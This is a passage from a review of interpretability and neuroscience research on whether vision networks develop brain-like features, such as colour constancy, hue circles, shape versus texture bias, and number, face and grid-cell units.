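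Their main network, DeepCC, has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, whose units take input from the whole image. For comparison, the team trained networks of the same design, called Deep65, on scenes with a single standard daylight. They then tested both on 330 chips under four new lights. The yellow and blue lights lay along the line on which natural daylight varies, and the red and green lights lay across it.

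The team scored each answer with the colour constancy index:

CCI = 1 − ΔE / s

Here ΔE is the distance between the chip the network chose and the correct one, and s is how far the light shifted the correct chip's colour from its colour in standard daylight. Both are measured in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal perceived differences. If the light shifts a chip by 10 units and the network's answer is 2 units off, the index is 0.8. A network that did not correct for the light would be about 10 units off and score about 0. Errors above 10 units would give negative scores.

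DeepCC identified the typical chip exactly in 80% of images. Its colour constancy index exceeded 0.83 in three-quarters of all images, which is near the top of the range measured in people. Deep65, which was not trained under varied light, mostly scored below zero, so DeepCC's constancy came from that training.

DeepCC relied heavily on the surroundings. Without the six patches, its typical accuracy fell to 40% and its median index to 0.62, and a quarter of the images scored below −0.43. The ten trained copies of DeepCC also differed in how much their performance depended on the patches. When the team pasted an object lit by one light into a room lit by another, the median index fell below zero, and errors grew with the difference between the two lights. Incongruous surroundings also disrupt human colour constancy.

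An index in the human range is weak evidence that a network works as people do. DeepCC scored 0.62 without the patches, which is in the upper half of that range. But a standard correction that involves no learning and divides each cone's response by the true colour of the light scored 0.65 on the ordinary scenes.

DeepCC compensated better for the yellow light than for the red one, with average indices of 0.96 and 0.82. People also seem to compensate better for changes in light along the blue–yellow line, since they notice those changes less. Flachot and colleagues attribute the network's bias to its training lights, which varied mostly along that line, and suggest that natural daylight may have had the same effect on people.

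### Early or gradual constancy

To find where constancy arises, Flachot and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of DeepCC to identify the chip. The constancy index rose almost steadily from the first layer to the fifth. Without the patches, it rose just as fast through the first two layers and more slowly after that, which suggests that the network starts to use the patches in the third layer.

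Many physiologists attribute more of colour constancy to early mechanisms. Cones adapt to the prevailing light, and some V1 cells respond to the colour contrast between an object and its background. Unlike the eye, DeepCC processes each image in isolation and has no built-in adaptation. Its early units also cover only a small part of the image, so they cannot compare an object with a distant wall. The gradual rise in constancy is partly a result of this design.

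The account of the brain may be incomplete as well. Damage to V4 impairs constancy in macaques, and people show better constancy for objects they know, which suggests a role for memory. The physiological results show that early stages contribute to constancy, but not that they complete it, so the conflict with DeepCC is smaller than it first appears. A direct comparison would require applying the same kind of probe to recordings from successive visual areas. Until then, the probe results are a better guide than physiology to which layers of DeepCC should contain constant colour features.

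### Hue as a known shape

Wavelengths form a line from violet to red, but people see purples as lying between blue and red, which closes the hues into a circle. In CIELAB, one axis runs from dark to light, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Hue is the angle around the lightness axis, and colours farther from that axis are less grey. A method that recovers human-like colour should therefore return features with this arrangement, which is a stricter test than finding some latents that respond to colour.

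Flachot and colleagues measured how differently each layer of DeepCC responded to every pair of colour chips. They then placed the chips as points in three dimensions, with distances reflecting these differences, and fitted the points to CIELAB. In the first fully connected layer, the points formed an almost perfect hue circle, and the fit explained 88% of the variance, where chance would rarely exceed about 10%. Training did not teach this arrangement directly, because it penalised every wrong chip equally, however similar its colour was to the correct one.

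Four other architectures named the chips more accurately than DeepCC and had at least as much constancy, but none of their layers fit the human colour space above 53%. The shared-property assumption therefore held for constancy in all five architectures, but for the human colour space only in DeepCC. A feature-discovery method that found no clear hue circle in the other four could well be correct.

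Researchers have also found hue circles in image generators, many of which work on images compressed by a separate autoencoder. According to *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), hue corresponds to an angle in the plane of two principal components, with a circular correlation of −0.69 (negative because the angle runs in the opposite direction to hue). *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports one direction for luminance and two for opposing colours in autoencoders of this kind, though the channels that carry colour also carry spatial information.

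These directions may come from the photographs. An autoencoder has to preserve colours to reproduce a picture. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) ran principal component analysis on simulated cone responses to natural scenes, without a network, and found one achromatic and two colour-contrast components. The same analysis of the original pixels would be a useful baseline.

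### How an SAE cuts up a circle

An SAE describes activations with separate directions, but a circle has no natural set of directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle in a plane. Each latent was active on one arc of the circle, and the arcs were shorter in SAEs with more latents.

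The sparsity penalty encourages splitting the same circle among more latents. If the circle has radius 1 and neighbouring latents have directions an angle α apart, a point midway between two neighbours needs both, and their activations add up to 1/cos(α/2). This total falls from 1.41 with 4 latents to 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24, so each extra latent lowers the penalty a little.

If the circle were hue, someone looking at the images that activated each of eight latents might label them "red", "orange", "yellow" and so on. Every label could be accurate, but the list would not show that the latents cover arcs of one continuous variable. It would also suggest that the network has eight colour features, when that number came from the size of the dictionary.

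Real colours also vary in saturation, which may change the outcome. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as angle, extra latents stopped improving the SAEs at about two per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. A plane of hue and saturation would then need only four latents, and adding lightness would make six. A researcher could easily mistake these six for latents representing red, green, blue, yellow, black and white, even if those colours had no special role in the network. The number of latents would therefore be poor evidence of human-like colour, and a researcher would have to check their exact directions.

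SAEs do fragment colour in at least one real language model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts containing hex codes, which specify colours on web pages. The activations lay near a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation along this surface smoothly changed which colour names the model predicted, so the model uses the surface. The SAEs spread the surface over latents that responded to overlapping ranges of hue. Across all the continuous variables in the study, the SAEs used more latents than the shapes required. This is evidence about SAEs rather than vision, since the model's input was text.

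Bhalla and colleagues recovered the colour surface by grouping latents afterwards. For each pair of latents, they estimated whether activity in one made activity in the other more or less likely, after controlling for all the other latents. Latents for different arcs of a circle tend not to be active together, so a strong negative link can be as informative as a positive one. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work. The researchers describe grouping by activity as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

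### Block-sparse methods

Another option is to build the grouping into the method. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces an SAE's single directions with blocks of several directions each. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use all its directions freely, with positive or negative coefficients.

A block with two directions could represent a hue θ at saturation r by the coefficients r cos θ and r sin θ. The method selects blocks by the length of this coefficient vector, √(r² cos² θ + r² sin² θ) = r, which measures how strongly the feature is present and does not depend on the hue. Splitting the hue circle into arcs therefore no longer has an advantage.

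On planted circles, spheres and other shapes, the block methods explained 93–97% of the variance in each feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This test favours the block methods, just as a test with planted directions favours SAEs.

The more useful test against known answers uses curves in InceptionV1. A single block responded to curves at every orientation, whereas each of Gorton's latents and each of the original curve neurons responds to only some of them. This supports the view that the network represents curve orientation as one continuous quantity.

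In the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found one block for luminance and another for cast shadows. They rendered twelve objects under a moving simulated sun, and the strength of the luminance block followed the known amount of light. This is better evidence than the median filtering behind the shadow label in DINOv2, because the researchers controlled the lighting. However, they chose the two blocks by searching for ones that varied with the lighting. They varied the sun's position but not its colour, and they report no block for colour or hue in any model.

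### Are four of the hues special?

In the nineteenth century the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that red, green, blue and yellow are the elements of colour appearance. People can see orange as a mixture of red and yellow, but each of these four "unique hues" can look unmixed. They also form opposing pairs, since no colour looks both red and green, or both blue and yellow.

Belsten, Frady and Olshausen asked whether these hues could come from the colours of natural scenes. They collected more than 225 million pixels from 503 calibrated images, leaving out pictures with man-made objects because people may have chosen the objects' colours to suit their own perception. They converted the pixels to cone responses, equalised the variance in every direction, and applied a version of Olshausen and Field's sparse coding in which coefficients cannot be negative, as in an SAE. The method treated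 each pixel as a separate colour and ignored its position.

Strongly coloured pixels are rarer than greyish ones, but more common than a bell curve with the same variance would predict. They are concentrated in certain directions in colour space, and sparse coding tends to align its vectors with these directions. With six vectors, the model learned black, white, red, green, blue and yellow. The coefficients for red and green were not active together, nor were those for blue and yellow, although nothing in the model required this.

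The vectors' directions are the important part of the result, because any six vectors could cover the space. When Belsten and colleagues rotated the four hue vectors away from their learned angles, the combined penalty for error and activity rose. The general pattern also held in each of the five image collections.

The number six, however, was partly the team's choice. They tried four to eight vectors, and only six gave the three opposing pairs that Hering described. With five, the model had no separate green, and with seven, black split into a brownish vector and a dark bluish or purplish one. The comparison with people is also approximate, because observers differ in which hues they call unique and the angles depend on how researchers scale the axes.

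Vision scientists still dispute whether the unique hues are special. Cells in the retina and the next stage of the visual pathway compare cone responses along axes that do not match Hering's pairs, and searches for neurons tuned to the unique hues have been largely inconclusive. Bosten and Boehm showed in 2014 that people can also describe colours in terms of teal, lime, orange and purple. In 2023, Conway and colleagues wrote of the end of Hering's theory. Belsten and colleagues found that a set based on Bosten and Boehm's four hues encoded natural colours less efficiently than their own learned set, but how efficiently a set encodes pixels does not establish how people see colour.

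The unique hues are therefore a risky known answer to test an SAE against. If the SAE returned latents for red, green, blue and yellow, it would match a finding that is itself in doubt. The match could also arise from the colours of the training images and the sparsity penalty alone, as it did for Belsten and colleagues, who used no network. A researcher would need to run the same SAE on the pixel colours and show that the network's activations gave a result that the pixels did not.

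### The missing test of constancy

Philipona and O'Regan explain the unique hues differently. They propose that these hues belong to surfaces whose effect on the cones changes relatively little with the illumination. If they are right, hue and constancy are closely connected. But neither Flachot's team nor the groups that studied colour with SAEs, block-sparse methods or sparse coding tested whether a feature-discovery method could find features that stay constant under changing light.

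DeepCC would be a good subject, because Flachot and colleagues have already shown that it has colour constancy and identified the layers where it develops. They also labelled every image with its chip and illumination. A researcher could train an SAE on each layer and measure how much each latent varies with the chip and with the illumination. Latents in the first layer should depend mostly on the light arriving from the object. If the method works, latents for surface colour should become easier to find in later layers.

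The scenes with the wrong background would allow a stricter check. The object's pixels stay the same while the light in the room changes, so a latent that detects only the colour of those pixels should not change. A latent for the surface colour that DeepCC infers should change with the room, even though the network's answer is then usually wrong. The check would compare latents with the colour the network infers, which may differ from both the physical colour and the colour a person would see.

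## Shape bias and texture bias, a finding now disputed

A young child who learns the name of a new object usually applies that name to other objects of the same shape, even if they differ in size or texture. Landau, Smith and Jones reported this shape bias in 1988. In the standard task, an experimenter shows the child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name and asks which other objects have that name too.

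Children's shape bias depends on the kind of word. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) reports that by age three, children extend a noun for an object to other things of the same shape, but extend an adjective by colour or texture. So children who ignore colour when extending a noun can still see it and use it when extending an adjective.

In 2017, Ritter and colleagues applied the idea to convolutional networks and found that shape mattered more than colour, as it does for children. Hosseini and colleagues reported contrary evidence a year later. Ritter's comparison also did not show whether shape mattered more than texture.

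### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture belong to different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Researchers call these cue-conflict images. The team made them by style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a network's activations match two photographs in different ways. For the object photograph, the activations have to match position by position. For the texture photograph, only certain sums have to match:

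G_ij = Σ_p aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

Here aᵢ(p) is the activation of filter i at position p. The sums record which patterns occur together but not where, so the cat can have the elephant's skin texture without the elephant's outline.

The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They made 1,280 images from these, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories matched in 80 images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

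Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. A network that names the shape in 12% of images and the texture in 48% scores 12/60, or 20%. The other 40% of its answers do not count.

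People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among convolutional networks, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1%, and VGG-16 17.2%. When the researchers told another group of people to ignore shape and answer by texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The network's shape bias rose to 81%, so its architecture evidently had not prevented it from using shape.

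### Training, and shape that networks encode but don't use

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) showed in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that less artificial changes to training also have a large effect. Developers usually train ImageNet networks on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a picture and often cut through the object's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of networks, they kept random crops but made them larger, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The training objective and the architecture had smaller effects.

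In the same study, researchers tested whether texture-biased networks still contain information about shape. They froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 and trained linear probes to classify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, probe accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Probe accuracy for shape fell in later layers, so the networks seem to discard some shape information before the output.

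AlexNet tended to classify images by texture, even though a probe could decode shape more easily than texture from its convolutional layers. The probe result does not show that AlexNet represents whole outlines, because a probe might identify a bicycle from part of a wheel.

### Burgert's objections and a different test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identified three faults in the original experiment:

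1. The textures carry colour and pieces of shape. The sums in style transfer include filters that respond to small contours, so a "chair texture" can contain recognisable parts of chairs.
2. The texture fills the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence across the image therefore receives more of it for the texture category.
3. The icons on the response screen show the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

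An experiment in the original study supports the second objection. When Geirhos and colleagues confined the texture to the objects' silhouettes, the networks' texture bias was weaker, although they considered these images harder to interpret.

Burgert and colleagues also argued that a conflict is the wrong test. A cue may win because it is conspicuous, even if the network could manage without it on ordinary pictures. They instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured

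accuracy retained = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on originals

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths an area but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any picture. Participants chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear".

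| Accuracy retained | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, vision transformer version | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

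Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But some newer designs still depended heavily on local shape. When the researchers suppressed it, EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy and MobileNetV3 kept 22%.

The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the 3 × 3 pieces were about 75 pixels across and the 6 × 6 pieces about 37. The drop from 83% to 28% suggests that ResNet-50 depends on local shapes, such as an animal's face or a wheel, that fit in the larger pieces but not in the smaller ones. It depends much less on how those parts fit together.

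ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, whereas people lost 2%, so the table does not show that the network treats texture as people do. The network also lost slightly more accuracy from reduced texture than from disrupted global shape. If "shape" means the outline of a whole object, these results are compatible with a network that depends at least as much on texture as on shape.

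The choice of pictures may also have made texture look less important. Burgert's team selected most of them because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, and such pictures may contain enough other evidence to make up for lost texture. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 retained an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. That task is also harder, so the choice of pictures may not explain the whole difference between the two analyses. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

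### How much each filter removes

Burgert and colleagues measured how far each alteration also damages what it should preserve. Their texture score averages local contrast and the share of fine detail in a picture. Their shape score averages two comparisons between the edges in the altered picture and those in the original. Most of their results were:

| Alteration | Meant to reduce | Texture score left | Shape score left |
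|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | Texture | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | Texture | 35% | 66% |
| Median filter | Texture | 36% | 51% |
| Box blur | Texture | 19% | 36% |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | Shape | 100% | 18% |
| Rotating the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid | Shape | 100% | 29% |

Every filter that removed texture also damaged edges. The median filter, which Fel's team used to suppress shadows when sorting depth latents in DINOv2, cut the shape score by about half at this setting.

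The study's central comparison is also uneven. The bilateral filter left about half of the texture score, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape score. ResNet-50 might have lost more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling was the stronger manipulation.

The texture and shape scores both have limits. Shuffling creates sharp borders between pieces, which add fine detail, but the texture score is capped at 100% and so cannot reflect this. The shape score compares edges at the same positions, so it falls when a piece moves, even if every contour inside it is intact. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations reduce features without eliminating them, and that the artificial borders could themselves affect networks.

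### Replies and further tests

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare alterations that do equal damage. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements that did not come from a trained network, and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage index is

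SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

which is zero if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. They blurred pictures to reduce texture and warped them with a distorted grid to disrupt shape. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested retained less accuracy under blur. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

Matching the damage is an improvement, but it may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of Burgert's main alterations. At one representative setting of the new alterations, four of the five networks already did worse under blur before any matching. Gaussian blur removed about a third of the shape score in Burgert's measurements, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from weakened edges.

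The index is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues chose the measurements that best separated the 800 original pictures, then calculated J_original from the same pictures. With up to 512 components available for 800 pictures, this probably made the originals look more separable than they were. So the index may partly measure how far a picture has changed rather than how much useful information it has lost.

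Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures. Agreement about the original cue-conflict images was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may therefore have favoured shape in the original experiment partly because they could not identify the texture.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the score because a network that is right about shape in 8% of images and about texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that is right about them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16 categories, their first answer matched the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither.

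ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on a new set of images from the same group, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. But the new set presents shape and texture separately and uses classes that people and networks can recognise from just one of the two. This selection may partly explain a result near 0.5, and the test no longer shows which cue a network would follow when the two conflict.

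Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, defends the texture bias but not the original images. Kayyam trained small networks to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, which they could do using either shape or texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks mostly followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the removal test both showed a texture bias.

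Kayyam attributes the bias to convolution, but the experiment only weakly supports this. A network without convolution also did better with texture alone, and results from pictures 28 pixels wide may not apply well to networks trained on photographs. Hermann's results also show that training can reverse the preference. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour without changing the underlying mechanism.

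Part of the disagreement is about what counts as shape. *Position*, the paper that accompanies those slides, argues that evidence for shape bias usually reflects local fragments rather than an understanding of global shape. Burgert's results fit this description quite well, since ResNet-50 depended far more on medium-sized parts than on their arrangement. Burgert calls those parts "local shape", whereas Kayyam does not count reliance on them as evidence that a network recognizes shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Baker, Cutler and colleagues, 2026) adds that shading, shadows and contours inside an object also convey shape, while many tests have used only the outer contour.

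Many researchers still start from the older finding. Baker and colleagues describe networks as more biased towards texture than people are. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) call the bias well known and inherent to convolution in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. Others use both kinds of test. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports results on cue-conflict images and on shuffled pictures.

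### Encoding, reliance and preference

Suppose that in 2020 a researcher had scored feature-discovery methods on whether they found texture features in ResNet-50. A method that returned mainly local shape features would have failed, even though, if Burgert and colleagues are right, it would have correctly identified what the network mostly uses. A poor method could have passed by returning a few texture features, which almost any network trained on photographs probably contains. After Jiang's results, requiring local shape instead would be just as risky.

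The dispute would matter less if researchers specified which of three properties they meant:

| Property | Meaning | Usual test | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The activations contain the information | A probe | Both shape and texture are readable |
| Reliance | Ordinary classification gets worse without the information | Removing it from pictures | Disputed |
| Preference | The information decides the answer when cues disagree | Cue-conflict images | Texture, on the original images |

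A network can rely on one cue to classify ordinary images but prefer another when the two conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a cat provides 3 units of evidence for "cat" from shape and 2 from texture, and that the strongest wrong category has 2.5. Without texture, the network is still right, by 3 to 2.5. Without shape, it is wrong, by 2 to 2.5, so it relies on shape. If a researcher then replaces the cat's texture with an elephant's and extends it across the background, texture provides twice as much evidence, 4 units, now for "elephant". The network answers "elephant", by 4 to 3, and so appears to prefer texture.

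A feature-discovery method works from activations, so by itself it can be expected to reveal only encoding, not the other two properties. InceptionV1 followed texture in 69% of the decisions that counted, yet it has neurons for curves and boundaries. An SAE that finds curve features there is correct, whichever cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict. Hermann's probes provide a more suitable known answer for AlexNet. The last convolutional layer should contain features that carry information about shape, and shape should be harder to recover from the layers after it.

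A researcher cannot tell how much a network relies on texture by counting texture latents. An SAE may divide texture among hundreds of latents because textures vary widely, even if the network could classify most pictures without using texture. To measure reliance, the researcher would have to remove the texture latents' contribution from the activations and see how much accuracy falls on ordinary photographs. This avoids blurring the picture, but it works only if the researcher has labelled the latents correctly and the SAE has captured most of the texture information.

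The same intervention on cue-conflict images could reveal a model's preference for shape or texture by showing which latents change its answer from "elephant" to "cat". The SAE may be less reliable on these images because it learned its dictionary from ordinary photographs and may reconstruct such unusual images poorly.

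## Brain-like features in untrained networks and other false matches

Many learning objectives produce Gabor-like filters, and some other brain-like features appear even in untrained networks. A researcher who credits such a feature to training has made a false match, because the feature would have appeared without training. Design choices and methods of analysis can also produce false matches.

### Units that respond to number

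Some neurons in monkeys, crows and people respond most strongly to a particular number of items, whatever the items look like. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for similar units in a convolutional network that had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs. They showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots, with seven images for each of 16 numbers in each of three sets. One set had dots of roughly equal size, another kept the total area and density constant, and the third varied the dots' shapes within a fixed outline.

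A unit counted as number-selective if its response depended significantly on the number of dots (P < 0.01) but not on the image set or on the interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Their tuning curves were lopsided on a linear scale and nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic one, like those of real neurons. A small network that received only these units' activity was 81% accurate at classifying whether two images had the same number of dots (chance was 50%). Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of learning to see objects.

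Number-tuned units do not need that learning. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found them in AlexNet after randomly shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer. The same group published the full study, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, in 2021 (Kim, Jang and colleagues). Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave Nasr's network fresh random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed the test, more than in the trained version. Fresh weights are the cleaner baseline because shuffling preserves the range of values that training produced.

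Random weights can easily produce a tuned unit. Suppose one earlier unit has activations of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dots, and another has activations of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 0. Neither peaks at four dots, but a unit that adds them has activations of 3, 5, 6, 5 and 3, which peak at four.

KAIST, the university where Kim and colleagues worked, presents their result as evidence that innate abilities can emerge from the statistics of feedforward wiring. On this reading, the units' resemblance to neurons is real and might explain why newborn animals respond to number. Zhang and Wu think the resemblance is an artefact of how Nasr's team selected the units.

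### Why the selective units disappeared

Zhang and Wu argued that 336 images were too few to test so many units. When they used 20 images per combination instead of seven, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 images it fell to zero.

This doesn't show that the original units were responding at random. If responses had nothing to do with the images, only about 1% of units should pass on average, whatever the sample size. But even a unit strongly tuned to number fails the test if image set has a significant effect on its response, and small effects are easier to detect with more images. Suppose image set accounts for 0.5% of the variation in a unit's response. The test would detect this effect, and so reject the unit, about 7% of the time with 336 images and about 93% of the time with 3,840 images (80 per combination).

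In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) give further evidence that the number of selective units is a poor guide to whether a network represents number. They trained networks on objects, number, or both, and tested them on 16,000 rendered images of everyday things. The object-trained network had 147 number-selective units (0.39%) but classified number poorly. The number-trained network had only 19 (0.05%), yet it classified number far better than chance. Zhang and Wu had also trained a network on number, and about 60% of its units still qualified as number-selective with 100 images per combination, so a large sample doesn't always eliminate such units.

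Nasr's units probably responded to something that varied with the number of dots. They may not have responded to number itself, since Brandes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger in which units selected with dot displays could not be used to decode number from realistic images. The clearer mistake was to attribute the units to object training without testing an untrained copy of the network.

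### Units that respond to faces

Monkeys also have neurons that respond much more to faces than to other objects. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for similar units in 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights. They used greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of non-face object, and controlled the brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.58%) responded significantly more to faces.

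Chance does not explain this result. The team selected units at P < 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests, so about 22 units would have passed by chance if faces and other objects had produced the same distribution of responses. The selected units also responded more to faces in images that the team had not used to select them, including computer-generated faces, and more to whole faces than to scrambled ones.

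But a random filter responds more to some shapes than to others, so among tens of thousands of units, a few will respond most to almost any category an experimenter chooses. Baek and colleagues found units selective for other objects too. They also counted each image position as a separate unit, and copies of the same filter at different positions differed in what they responded to most. Pospisil's team had doubted one curvature-tuned unit in AlexNet for a similar reason.

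Two of the checks are weaker than they appear. The units' average face-selectivity index did not differ significantly from that of monkey neurons (P = 0.08), although the whole distributions did differ in a separate test. Both groups contained only units or neurons already identified as face-selective, which makes similar averages more likely. The researchers also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value, with little effect. But in a network like AlexNet, multiplying all the weights by a constant mostly rescales the activations and leaves each unit's preferences largely unchanged.

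Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring could give newborn animals a primitive preference for faces, which experience then refines. Infant primates do prefer to look at face-like objects, and people blind from birth have brain regions selective for faces and other categories. But monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face regions.

In AlexNet, too, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports substantially fewer category-selective units in an untrained copy than in trained ones. So for faces, unlike for number in Zhang and Wu's test, a trained network has more selective units than the untrained baseline, and training could explain the difference. The size of that difference may depend on how selectivity is defined. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues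 (2020) applied several published selectivity measures to units in AlexNet and got different results.

### Grid cells and the choice of target

An untrained network is not always the right comparison. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists think they help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements. In 2018, researchers reported that networks trained on this task also develop grid cells, which suggested that the task explains why the brain has them.

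*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, points out flaws in some of the early matches. The grids that Cueva and Wei found in their networks were often square. Whittington and colleagues found hexagonal grids, but they had built the separate modules (groups of grid cells with the same spacing) into their model.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, trained networks with many different settings and traced the grid cells to specific design choices, especially the target that the network has to predict. Many models predict the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around a single location. In some models this response is a difference of two bell curves, a narrow one for the centre minus a wide one for the surround. If their widths are σ and 2σ and their volumes are equal, the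 strength of the pattern at spatial frequency k (in radians per unit of distance) is

F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and greatest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ. For σ = 10 cm the wavelength is 65 cm, and three waves of that length at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal grid with a spacing of about 75 cm. A single bell curve has its maximum at k = 0, so it sets no particular spacing. A researcher who chooses the surround can therefore set the grid's spacing without intending to.

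Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed one of the criticised models, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*. They argued that hexagonal grids emerge reliably under the conditions where their theory predicts them, but not under others. This is a good defence of the theory, but in making it they conceded that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells. The critics did not deny that trained networks can have grid cells. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites a 2023 paper from the critics' group on a self-supervised network that develops several modules of them.

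The 2026 review gives a stronger argument for path integration. Objectives that only require a good code for position can produce hexagonal grids, but the axes of different cells' grids do not line up. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain. Alignment is therefore better evidence than hexagonal grids that the task matters. The match is still incomplete. Established models of grid cells rely on cells that combine position with the direction of movement, and no trained model has reproduced this mechanism.

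In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) also report grid-like patterns in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as support for the general usefulness of grid codes, but it also makes grid-like patterns weaker evidence that a network has learned to navigate.

### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods for studying the brain on a chip whose workings engineers fully understand. They applied the methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games.

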